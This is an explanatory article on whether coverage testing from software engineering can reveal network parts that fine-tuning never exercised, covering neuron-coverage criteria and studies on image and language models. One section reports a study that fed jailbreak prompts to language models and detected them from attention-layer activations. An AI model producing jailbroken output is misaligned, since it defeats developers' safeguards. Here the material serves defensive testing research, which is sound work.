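# Can software-testing methods find what fine-tuning never exercised in a neural network?

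## What coverage testing is and what it means to exercise a circuit

Coverage testing records which parts of a program run during its tests. Programmers have relied on it for decades, and since 2017 researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, the trained systems behind image recognition and chatbots. It might show which parts of a network went unused during fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general language model to sort customer emails by department. The model's earlier training left it with machinery for other tasks, such as translating or writing code, and possibly for things nobody intended. The company would like to know which of that machinery the emails never activated, because it may still work exactly as it did before and nobody at the company has looked at it.

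It is easy to say what it means for a test to exercise part of an ordinary program. Most of the difficulty with networks arises because the reasons it is easy for programs don't apply to them.

### One short program

The function below computes the postage on a parcel. A parcel should cost 5 euros, plus 3 euros if it weighs 10 kilos or more, and the price should double if the parcel goes abroad.

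```
def fee(weight, abroad):
    price = 5
    if weight > 10:
        price = price + 3
    if abroad:
        price = price * 2
    return price
```

A programmer writes two tests for domestic parcels, one weighing 2 kilos (expected price 5 euros) and one weighing 20 kilos (expected price 8 euros). Both pass, but neither runs the line that doubles the price, so they would miss an error there. Both tests also run a faulty comparison without detecting the mistake. The code checks for "more than 10" kilos instead of "10 or more", so it charges 5 euros instead of 8 for a parcel of exactly 10 kilos.

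Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run, here five out of six. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is stricter because it requires every decision to come out both true and false at some point, and the two tests produce three of the four outcomes. The gap between the measures would be wider with a single test of a 20-kilo parcel going abroad, which would run all six statements but produce only two of the four outcomes. If the programmer adds a third test, a 2-kilo parcel sent abroad, both measures reach 100%, but the mistake at 10 kilos remains.

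A still stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies to decisions that combine several conditions. Suppose the last rule becomes "if abroad or island". A parcel going abroad and a parcel going to neither place make the decision come out both ways, but both tests would also pass if the programmer had forgotten "island". MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so it requires a third test with an island address. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for NASA, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) report aircraft software containing decisions with more than 36 conditions. At a hundred tests a second, trying all combinations of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC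 can require as few as 37 tests. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical class of flight software. MC/DC would not help with the 10-kilo parcel, because "weight > 10" is a single condition and the existing tests already make it come out both ways.

Mutation testing does help. The tester makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) describes the classical method, in which a test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the altered copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Changing "+ 3" to "+ 4" makes the 20-kilo test fail, so that test kills the mutant. Changing "more than 10" to "10 or more" makes no test fail. A tester who investigates this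 surviving mutant will find that the two versions differ only at exactly 10 kilos, then check the rule for that case and discover that the mutant was right and the original wrong. No test can kill a mutant that behaves just like the original, so testers leave these "equivalent" mutants out of the score when they can identify them. The method also assumes that real programs are close to correct and that tests good enough to catch small faults will catch most large ones, but both assumptions are harder to state for a network.

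Fault injection disturbs a program's working conditions, and sometimes its code, to see how the whole system copes. It evaluates the program, whereas mutation testing evaluates the tests. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes software fault injection as a way to anticipate worst cases by deliberately introducing faults. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do something similar with memory. They replace the routine that allocates memory with one that fails on the first request, run a database operation, and check that the engine handled the error properly. Then they make the second request fail, then the third, and so on until the operation finishes without meeting a failure. They simulate disk errors and power cuts in much the same way.

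SQLite's developers use every method described so far. Their tests reach 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC of the core code. They also disable the compiled program's branch instructions one at a time and check that at least one test fails each time. Even so, when a much better kind of fuzzer (a tool that generates odd or malformed inputs) appeared in 2014, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite "for a while", including a few cases where it computed wrong results.

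### A list of what did not run, or a score

People use coverage for two purposes, and the evidence for each differs. One is to list the lines that did not run, so that someone can look at them. The other is to score a set of tests, on the assumption that one with 90% coverage must be better than one with 70%. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, said in *Test Coverage* (2012) that coverage is useful for finding untested code but "of little use as a numeric statement of how good your tests are".

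*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) was the largest test of the coverage score when it came out. Inozemtseva and Holmes took five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines and drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests, a thousand at each of several fixed sizes from 3 tests to 3,000. For each suite they measured statement, decision and modified condition coverage and counted the mutants it killed. Bigger suites have more coverage and also catch more faults, so coverage predicted fault detection better when suite size was ignored. In that case, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed, counting only mutants in code the suite had run, was between 0.50 and 0.84 for four of the five programs, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suites identically. Among suites of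 equal size the correlation was low to moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. The stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage.

The correlation was stronger when Inozemtseva and Holmes counted all the mutants, including those in code that a suite never ran. This is expected, because a test cannot catch a fault in a line it does not execute. Much of what we can learn from coverage about a test suite seems to be this one fact, which supports using the list of code the tests missed but not the coverage score. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise recommended coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program and advised against using it as a quality target.

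Six years later, Holmes joined a group that criticized the method. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argued that nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random, and that when size and coverage rise together, holding one constant is bound to weaken the apparent effect of the other. They also showed that some correlations have a low ceiling. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests could expose the fault, and a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time. With so few misses to explain, even a perfect measure could not correlate with success above 0.56. This limit affects studies that ask whether a suite caught one particular fault. It affects Inozemtseva and Holmes less, because they graded their suites by the share of mutants caught. Chen and colleagues then ran a different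 experiment on 231 real faults, adding tests one at a time and keeping a test only if it covered something new. The resulting suites caught more faults than random suites of the same size.

The coverage score is therefore less reliable than the list of uncovered code, though it has some use. Choosing tests to reach uncovered code works better than choosing them at random, but a high percentage is poor evidence that a finished suite is good. The company with the email sorter needs the list. Aviation engineers use coverage for a similar purpose. The tests they write from requirements tend to miss code that no requirement called for, and that code may do something nobody wanted. Hayhurst and colleagues give this as a main reason for checking coverage. People who apply coverage to neural networks hope that an unused part of a network might also be a clue to unintended behavior.

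### What a network has in place of lines

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. In the standard design, described in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A popular choice of function, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples, and fine-tuning continues this with new examples. A language model reads text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and each neuron produces a new activation for each token.

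A single neuron seldom performs a recognisable task by itself, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state a given city was in. They found small groups of neurons that encoded the step from city to state, and changing the activity of these groups changed the model's answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar earlier work on arithmetic, which found small sets of neurons that detect, for example, the range a number falls in.

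The concepts a network uses need not line up with its neurons. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that responds to some recognisable property of the input. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and to rebuild the activations from them. The dictionary could serve as the list of items for a coverage tool to check. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses it this way, defining a data set's missing features as those that a reference set activates and the data set does not. But a list of features is less fixed than a list of program lines. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)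 reports that SAEs can perform well after training on fairly little data, but that a new training run reliably finds the same features only with much more.

Neurons, circuits and features are all things one could count. What is missing is an obvious sense in which any of them fails to run. In the postage program a home parcel skips the doubling line, and the computer does not execute it. A typical network skips next to nothing. It performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, and only the numbers differ. Pei and colleagues measured this directly: for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code, while it pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above their activation threshold. (Some large language models do contain a router that sends each token through a few blocks of weights and leaves out the others. Those blocks are a closer match to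 unrun code, but they are very coarse, and inside each of them the problem returns.)

The closest equivalent to an unrun line is a neuron that outputs zero, because it then has no influence on the neurons after it. But the neuron's output has still been computed. When a neuron that detects French outputs zero on an English email, this is more like the line "if abroad" evaluating to false than like the doubling line not running. Many language models also use smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, so somebody has to decide how large an activation counts as "on". The next section covers formulas for this. Whatever the choice, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a proper coverage criterion must never fall when someone adds a test and must have a known maximum. The variance of a neuron's activations fails the first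 requirement. Two inputs that give +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two more that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set exercises the neuron at least as much.

### Three senses of "exercised"

Panichella and Liem compare training to test-driven development, in which the programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes them. In this comparison the training data correspond to the test suite, so it is reasonable to ask about the coverage of a fine-tuning set. But a training example usually changes the model, whereas running a test leaves the program unchanged. Saying that the data "exercised" a circuit can therefore mean that the circuit was active (it responded to the data), that it was updated (training changed its weights), or that it was elicited (the model produced the behaviour the circuit supports, and something graded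 the result).

The email sorter shows how fine-tuning can activate and adjust a circuit without ever testing the behaviour it causes. Suppose the original model has a circuit that recognises threats to sue and, when the model writes replies, leads it to promise refunds the company does not owe. The fine-tuning set contains many angry emails, so the circuit is often active. Sending those emails to the legal department depends on recognising the threat, so training probably adjusts the circuit's weights too. But during fine-tuning the model outputs only the name of a department, so the unwanted promise never appears and no grader can mark it down. If the company later lets the same model answer its customers, the promises may well return.

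Small changes to the set-up give other combinations of activity and updating. Engineers often freeze most of a model's weights to save money, and a circuit that lies wholly in the frozen part is as active as before but is not updated. A circuit can also be updated without being active, because some training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. A later section covers how the training signal reaches a unit or fails to.

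A tool that records activations would mark the lawsuit circuit as covered. That is correct if coverage means activity, but the faulty comparison in the postage program was also covered in that sense, since every test ran it and none caught it. Under the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reprint, code counts as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirements, which is close to what "elicited" means here. Most published experiments on networks measure activity, and they do so on test suites rather than on fine-tuning data.

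## The case for neuron coverage

A programmer writes the rules of a postage program as lines of code, but a network's rules are weights set by training, which determine when each neuron responds. Supporters of neuron coverage conclude that if no test has activated a neuron, part of the network's logic is unchecked.

Pei and colleagues illustrated the danger with an imaginary network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. A clown's red nose activates both, and the network might mistake the clown for a car. Random photographs would rarely reveal this error because few show red noses. The example is a good argument for unusual tests but a weaker one for counting activated neurons, because photographs of an ordinary face and a red car would together activate both neurons without producing the error.

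### DeepXplore

Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one input. (The formula in the DeepXplore paper uses "for all" inputs, but the surrounding text makes clear that one is enough.) Pei and colleagues built the measure into a tool, also called DeepXplore, that searches for inputs that networks get wrong. It needs several networks trained for the same task, because it uses disagreement between them in place of a human grader. If two driving networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one must be wrong.

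The search starts from an input on which all the networks agree. The tool picks one network whose answer it will try to change and one neuron that no input has activated so far. With three networks, it then alters the input x in small steps to increase

F₂(x) + F₃(x) − λ₁F₁(x) + λ₂f(x)

where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the networks' confidence in the original answer, f is the activation of the chosen neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. Raising this sum keeps networks 2 and 3 at the original answer, moves network 1 away from it and activates the neuron. The tool calculates which small change to the input raises the sum fastest, much as training calculates which small change to the weights reduces the error. Users can restrict the changes, for example to making a picture lighter or darker.

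Pei and colleagues tried this in 2017 on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. The networks processed handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each. One driving network steered correctly round a bend in one picture but into the guardrail in a slightly darker version of it. The generated inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs.

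The number of errors found is weak evidence for neuron coverage, because the search also targeted disagreement directly. In three runs on the digit networks, Pei and colleagues compared the search with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and without it (λ₂ = 0). Including the term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first run. The altered images were 7% to 30% further from the originals, measured pixel by pixel. Pei and colleagues count this as greater diversity, but a larger change to an image need not expose a different fault.

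A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the idea better. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. A data set without any eights would therefore tend to leave inactive some neurons that eights activate, and the list of inactive neurons is useful only if this is true.

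### A range for each neuron

A single threshold treats all neurons alike, although their usual activations differ widely. A neuron whose output always stays between 0.01 and 0.05 can never pass a threshold of 0.25, however much it varies within that range. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) raised this objection in *DeepGauge*, along with another about scaling. DeepXplore rescales each layer's activations separately for every input, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1, so a scaled value of 0.3 can correspond to different raw activations for two inputs.

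DeepGauge proposes running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation. It calls the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Three of its criteria use these ranges, and a fourth compares neurons within a layer.

| Criterion | What counts as covered | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | A neuron that exceeds a fixed threshold on at least one input | All neurons |
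| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) | A section of a neuron's recorded range, after dividing the range into k equal sections, that at least one input reaches | k × all neurons |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | An end of a neuron's recorded range, upper or lower, that at least one input goes beyond | 2 × all neurons |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | A neuron that exceeds its highest recorded activation on at least one input | All neurons |
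| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | A neuron that is among the k most active in its layer on at least one input | All neurons |

A layer of three neurons is enough to show how they work. Suppose four inputs produce these activations:

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.25, A and C are covered, so NC is 2/3. At 0.5, only A is covered, so NC falls to 1/3. For TKNC with k = 1, the most active neuron is A on inputs 1 and 4 and C on inputs 2 and 3, so TKNC is 2/3. TKNC counts C as covered even though its activation never exceeds 0.3.

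If these four inputs are the training data, A's recorded range runs from 0 to 0.9, and k = 3 divides it at 0.3 and 0.6. A test set that repeated only inputs 2, 3 and 4 would reach the lower two sections and miss the top one. If a new input then raises A to 1.4 while B and C stay within their ranges, SNAC is 1/3 because one of the three neurons has exceeded its recorded maximum. NBC is 1/6 because A has passed one of the six range limits, two for each neuron. Adding this input to the first four would not change NC at either threshold, since A was already covered.

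To test their criteria, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong) to ordinary test images. In LeNet-4, a network that classifies digits, one set of adversarial examples raised SNAC from 13.5% to 27.7% and KMNC with 10,000 sections from 39.7% to 52.3%. NC hardly changed. They took this as a sign that higher coverage on their criteria may make finding defects more likely.

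However, the adversarial examples doubled the size of the test set, and more inputs of any kind tend to raise SNAC. If N training inputs and n test inputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to produce a neuron's highest activation. The chance that a test input produces it is therefore n/(N + n). With 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images this is 1/7, or about 14%, and the ordinary test images gave 13.5% on LeNet-4 and 14.9% on the larger LeNet-5. Another 10,000 ordinary images should have raised SNAC to about 25%. Of the eight adversarial sets for these two networks, only one did better than that. (The agreement with 14% may be partly luck. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, found a SNAC of only about 1% for their own copies of the LeNet networks on the same data, so details of training and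 implementation clearly matter.)

The results on photographs are harder to explain by the number of test images alone. ImageNet has more than 1.4 million training images, and Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test images. If they recorded ranges on the whole training set, fewer than 1% of neurons would go out of range by chance, even after they doubled the number of test images. Yet in ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, SNAC was 4.7% for the ordinary images and 13.1% after they added one of the adversarial sets.

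### Pairs of neurons

All these criteria measure neurons separately or rank them within a layer, and none records whether one neuron affects another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC for this purpose because it checks that each condition can change a decision by itself. In their version, the condition is a neuron in one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. A neuron counts as on if the weighted sum it receives is zero or more, and off otherwise.

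Two inputs give sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if the first neuron switches on or off, every other neuron in its layer stays on or off as before, and the second neuron switches too. Sun and colleagues added three variants because a neuron can change a lot without switching. In sign-value coverage, the first neuron switches and the second changes by a large amount without switching. The tester defines what counts as large, such as a doubling. Value-sign coverage reverses this, and in value-value coverage both neurons change by a large amount without switching.

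They proved that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, meaning that a test set with full sign-sign coverage always has full neuron coverage. Suppose a test set never switches on some neuron b. Then b never changes, so no pair with b in second place can be covered, and the test set cannot reach full sign-sign coverage. The converse is false. A single input that switched on every neuron would give full neuron coverage but no sign-sign coverage, because covering a pair takes two inputs.

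Usman and colleagues found that, on four image networks, the standard test sets reached between 91% and 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, but only between 6% and 44% sign-sign coverage.

But sign-sign coverage does not establish that the first neuron caused the change in the second, as an example from Sun and colleagues' own paper shows. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives 2 times the output of neuron a₁, minus 7 times that of a₂, plus that of a₃. On the first input, a₁ outputs 0.4 and the others output 0, so the sum is 0.8. On the second input, a₁ is off and a₂ outputs 2, so the sum is −14 and the neuron switches off. The pair counts as covered because a₁ switched, while a₂ counted as on both times and a₃ as off. But the change in a₂ is what switched the neuron off, since switching off a₁ alone would have lowered the sum only to 0, which still counts as on. This cannot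 happen in ordinary MC/DC, because a condition that stays true has not changed.

Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit networks and reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 6% and 19% of the resulting input pairs were adversarial examples. Their method searched for pairs of inputs that were as close together as possible, so these figures reflect the search as well as the criterion. The computation required also grows quickly with layer size. Two neighbouring layers with 10,000 neurons apiece form 100 million neuron pairs, and a tester has to compare inputs two at a time. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, left sign-sign coverage out of their study of language models because it takes too much computation.

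### Turning the criteria on fine-tuning data

The company with the email sorter could apply these criteria to its fine-tuning data instead of a test set. It would run all the emails through the fine-tuned model, record each neuron's highest activation, and list the neurons that stayed below the threshold. Usman and colleagues' tool, DNNCov, does something similar for test sets on small networks. It counts how many inputs cover each neuron and colours a diagram of the network from white for the least covered neurons to red for the most. The counts are useful because one or two inputs may not be enough to show what a neuron does.

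A list of inactive neurons would include some that are inactive on everything. To remove them, the company could run a broad sample of other text through the same model, including translations, code and conversation. If neuron B in the example above is zero on every email but reaches 2 on French text, it belongs on the list. If it is also zero on the broad sample, it is probably of no interest.

The broad sample can also supply the ranges for KMNC. Suppose neuron A never exceeds 0.9 on the emails but reaches 2.7 on the broad sample. NC would mark A as covered, while KMNC with three sections would show that the emails never pushed it into the upper two. A circuit might behave differently at those higher activations, and the company would know that fine-tuning had not covered them.

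Alternatively, the company could record the ranges on the emails themselves and check whether later inputs push any neuron outside them. This needs little adaptation, because KMNC, NBC and SNAC already use ranges recorded on training data. If B was zero on every email, any later input that activates it will count towards SNAC.

But many harmless inputs will register too. If the company records ranges on 10,000 emails and then receives 10,000 more of the same kind, the formula n/(N + n) gives 1/2, so about half of the neurons that vary will exceed their recorded maximum at least once. The rate may be higher in practice. Ren and colleagues took ranges from the training sets of fine-tuned language models, and between 45% and 50% of neurons exceeded their maximum across 5,000 ordinary texts that the models classified correctly. The smallest of these training sets had 25,000 texts, so chance would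 account for at most a sixth of the neurons.

A margin would filter out many of the small overshoots. When Ma and colleagues required an activation to exceed the recorded maximum by at least one standard deviation, SNAC for the ordinary test images on LeNet-4 dropped from 13.5% to 0.7%. (A later section covers surprise adequacy, which compares an input's activations as a whole with those from training.)

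The company must also decide how to combine a neuron's activations across the tokens in an email. Ren and colleagues averaged them, which gives a stable figure but can hide a neuron that responds to a single word. If a neuron reaches 5 on the word "sue" and is zero on the other 199 tokens, its average is only 0.025. The highest activation on any token would better show which neurons the emails activated.

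Recording each neuron's activation range over a language model's full training data is impractical. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) left out KMNC, NBC and SNAC for this reason when they compared coverage criteria in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took them 5.2 terabytes. But a fine-tuning set is usually far smaller than the original training data, and a range takes only two numbers per neuron, which a program can update as it processes each example.

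### Evidence from language models

Zhou and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that coverage measures something useful in language models. They proposed that coverage under a good criterion should rise little with redundant tests, rise clearly with tests that make the model misbehave, and behave similarly across models. Their redundant tests were paraphrases of questions already in the set, and their misbehaviour tests were jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse.

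Zhou and colleagues tested four models: OPT-125M (125 million weights), Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it (27 billion weights). Their basic test set had 1,500 ordinary questions. In some versions they added 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts, and in others they replaced 500 of the questions to keep the size the same. They measured attention layers, which carry information between tokens, separately from MLP layers, which have the standard design described earlier. Attention layers have no neurons in the usual sense, so "neuron" there presumably means one of the numbers the layer outputs.

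The table gives the average change across the four models, relative to the coverage of the basic set.

| Criterion and layers | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreak prompts added | 500 questions replaced by paraphrases | 500 questions replaced by jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, attention | +3.2% | +15.2% | −4.0% | +10.7% |
| NC, MLP | +0.9% | +3.0% | −3.6% | −0.5% |
| TKNC, attention | +7.5% | +17.4% | −5.6% | +5.6% |
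| TKNC, MLP | +6.4% | +15.2% | −11.0% | +0.8% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that NC and TKNC met all three requirements reasonably well. Three other criteria did worse, either because they treated paraphrases as new or because their results varied too much between models. The last column is the fairest comparison because it keeps the test set the same size, and a larger set would raise coverage anyway. There, the jailbreak prompts still raised coverage in the attention layers, but the effect almost disappeared in the MLP layers, which is a poor result for a method that is supposed to count neurons. NC also needed a separate threshold for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest.

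The rise may also have little to do with misbehaviour. Jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary questions in wording and subject as well as in their effect. Zhou and colleagues included two models without safety training, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B. Adding the jailbreak prompts raised NC in the attention layers most in Pythia-12B, by 24%. They suggest that unusual templates and instructions may account for some of the difference in such models. They also measured coverage at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so an unsuccessful jailbreak prompt could raise coverage as much as a successful one.

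The activations were still useful in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreak prompts from the number of active neurons in each attention layer, and it averaged 93.6% accuracy across three models. On three kinds of jailbreak prompt not seen in training, it caught between 77% and 100%. The counts therefore contain information about the prompt, but the classifier had to be trained on thousands of labelled examples, and a company looking for an unknown behaviour has no labelled examples of it.

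In a small trial on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they also used coverage to choose which test prompts to develop further. After five rounds, this produced 32 successful prompts, compared with 12 with random selection. This fits Chen and colleagues' result for ordinary programs.

Ren and colleagues tried to separate the effect of errors from that of unfamiliar text. They altered texts in two ways, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. A missing category of text made a much bigger difference. In Llama-2, SNAC was 33% for 5,000 texts from one category and 45% for 5,000 split evenly between two. In BERT, an older and smaller language model, NC at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 68% to 83%. Across the models and criteria, coverage ranked the sets as expected in 30 of 33 cases. The exceptions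 included NC at a threshold of 0.25 in BERT, where the single-category set already covered every neuron.

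## The case that neuron coverage is uninformative

Critics of neuron coverage raise four objections. A few ordinary inputs already cover almost every neuron. The coverage score depends on a threshold nobody knows how to set. When test sets are the same size and their inputs are equally unfamiliar, higher coverage is barely related to finding more faults. Deliberately raising coverage also tends to produce unnatural inputs.

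Even if coverage is a poor score for a data set, the list of inactive neurons may still be useful. All the experiments in this section evaluated coverage as a score for test suites, mostly by checking whether a higher percentage went with more errors. None of them listed the neurons that a fine-tuning set left inactive and then checked what those neurons did, so they provide only indirect evidence about the list.

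### Saturation

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports, citing Sun and colleagues, that 25 random inputs are enough to bring neuron coverage close to 100%. Sekhon's own experiments used the DeepXplore code with a threshold of zero. On LeNet-1, a digit-recognition network, two generated inputs covered every neuron, and the search found many more errors after that. Coverage does not always saturate so quickly, since ten random digits covered only 30.5% of neurons on average across three LeNet networks.

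Neuron coverage saturates because a neuron counts as covered after one activation. If a neuron responds to a share p of all inputs, the chance that none of n random inputs activates it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 7% after 25 inputs for a neuron that responds to one input in ten, and below 1% after 5,000 inputs for one that responds to one in a thousand. In a large data set, only neurons that respond very rarely are likely to stay uncovered.

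Ren and colleagues measured the coverage that 5,000 correctly classified texts achieved in three fine-tuned language models: BERT (110 million weights), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The table gives averages for classification tasks.

| Criterion | BERT | T5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60.3% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 83.0% | 70.1% | 37.1% |
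| KMNC, 10 sections | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 93.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| SNAC | 49.9% | 49.8% | 45.1% |

A score this close to its maximum is useless for comparing data sets. Ren and colleagues also built a set of the same size, mostly from slightly altered copies of a few texts. In BERT, NC at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 was the same for this set as for the 5,000 different texts.

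Saturation also harms the list of inactive neurons, though less. For the email sorter, an empty list would mean only that each neuron had passed the threshold on at least one email. A neuron that detects French would drop off the list if a single email with a French postal address activated it, even if the other 9,999 emails did not. The company can largely fix this by counting how many emails activate each neuron, as DNNCov does for test sets, and looking at the neurons with the lowest counts.

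Supporters reply that finer criteria saturate less, and the table partly supports this: KMNC leaves more room with 100 sections than with 10, and SNAC leaves about half the neurons uncovered. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that natural inputs are very sparse in the space these criteria divide. If most sections are still empty, almost any new input will fill a few and raise coverage.

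*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from an image network called ResNet-20. (This Chen is not the one whose team studied ordinary programs.) In that network, 5,000 test images covered 58.5% of KMNC's sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. KMNC had not saturated, but it rose more with ordinary images than with adversarial examples. Finer criteria therefore answer the complaint about saturation without making the score a better guide to quality.

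### The choice of threshold

In the table above, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers Llama-2's coverage on the same texts from 96.6% to 37.1%. The effect is even larger in image networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of ordinary images in eight networks at four thresholds that earlier researchers had used. Average coverage was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75.

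The threshold also changes which network appears best tested. DenseNet121, a 121-layer image network, had the highest coverage of the eight networks at a threshold of 0 (96.5%) and the lowest at 0.75 (0.16%).

The choice of threshold can even reverse the apparent correlation between coverage and errors. In one part of their main experiment, described at the end of this section, Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked a ten-layer digit network and compared the resulting test suites. Suites with higher coverage tended to contain fewer errors when coverage was measured at a threshold of 0 (a correlation of −0.67), but more errors when it was measured at 0.2 (0.76). The suites and errors were identical in both comparisons, so a researcher who reported only one threshold could have drawn either conclusion.

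This objection applies to the list as much as to the score. For Llama-2, a threshold of 0.25 would put about 3% of neurons on the list and a threshold of 0.75 about 63%, and nothing in the model or the texts shows which threshold is right.

The company could rank the neurons instead of using a fixed threshold. It would divide each neuron's highest activation on the emails by its highest activation on a broad sample of other text, then examine the neurons with the lowest ratios first. It would still have to choose how far down the ranking to look, but that choice would not change the order. This is a reasonable repair, but the critics' experiments did not test it.

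### Coverage and faults

In a second paper, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) explain why coverage might work for programs but fail for networks. They trace the value of code coverage to two conditions. First, inputs that run the same part of a program tend to either all fail or all pass, so a tester can skip duplicates. Second, a set of tests that reaches many parts of a program is diverse, so it is more likely to find rare faults.

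Adversarial examples violate the first condition. In the earlier of the two papers, Li and colleagues reported from a preliminary experiment that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide into regions. A network can therefore handle one input correctly and get a nearby input in the same region wrong, so one correct result is weak evidence about the rest of the region. They concluded that coverage-guided tools had probably found so many errors because they also searched for adversarial examples directly. DeepXplore's own results support this conclusion, since adding the coverage term to its search reduced the number of disagreements.

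The second paper shows that activations can still be useful to a tester. Li and colleagues wanted to estimate a network's accuracy on new data without labelling all of it. They divided the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into equal sections, much as KMNC does. They then chose a small sample whose spread over the sections resembled that of the whole data set, rather than trying to reach every section once. This took only about half as many labelled inputs as random sampling for the same precision. How often inputs reached each section was informative for this purpose, but coverage records only whether a section was reached.

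Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test of the link between coverage and errors. They combined nine pairs of networks and data sets, covering photographs, digits, driving and speech, with several ways of making adversarial examples, for 29 combinations in all. For each combination they drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs. Each set had a different random share of adversarial examples, so the sets varied in how many errors they contained but not in size. They then calculated the rank correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial examples, and counted a correlation of 0.4 or more as at least moderate.

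| Correlation with the share of adversarial examples | KMNC | SNAC |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or stronger, positive | 1 | 5 |
| Weak, positive | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
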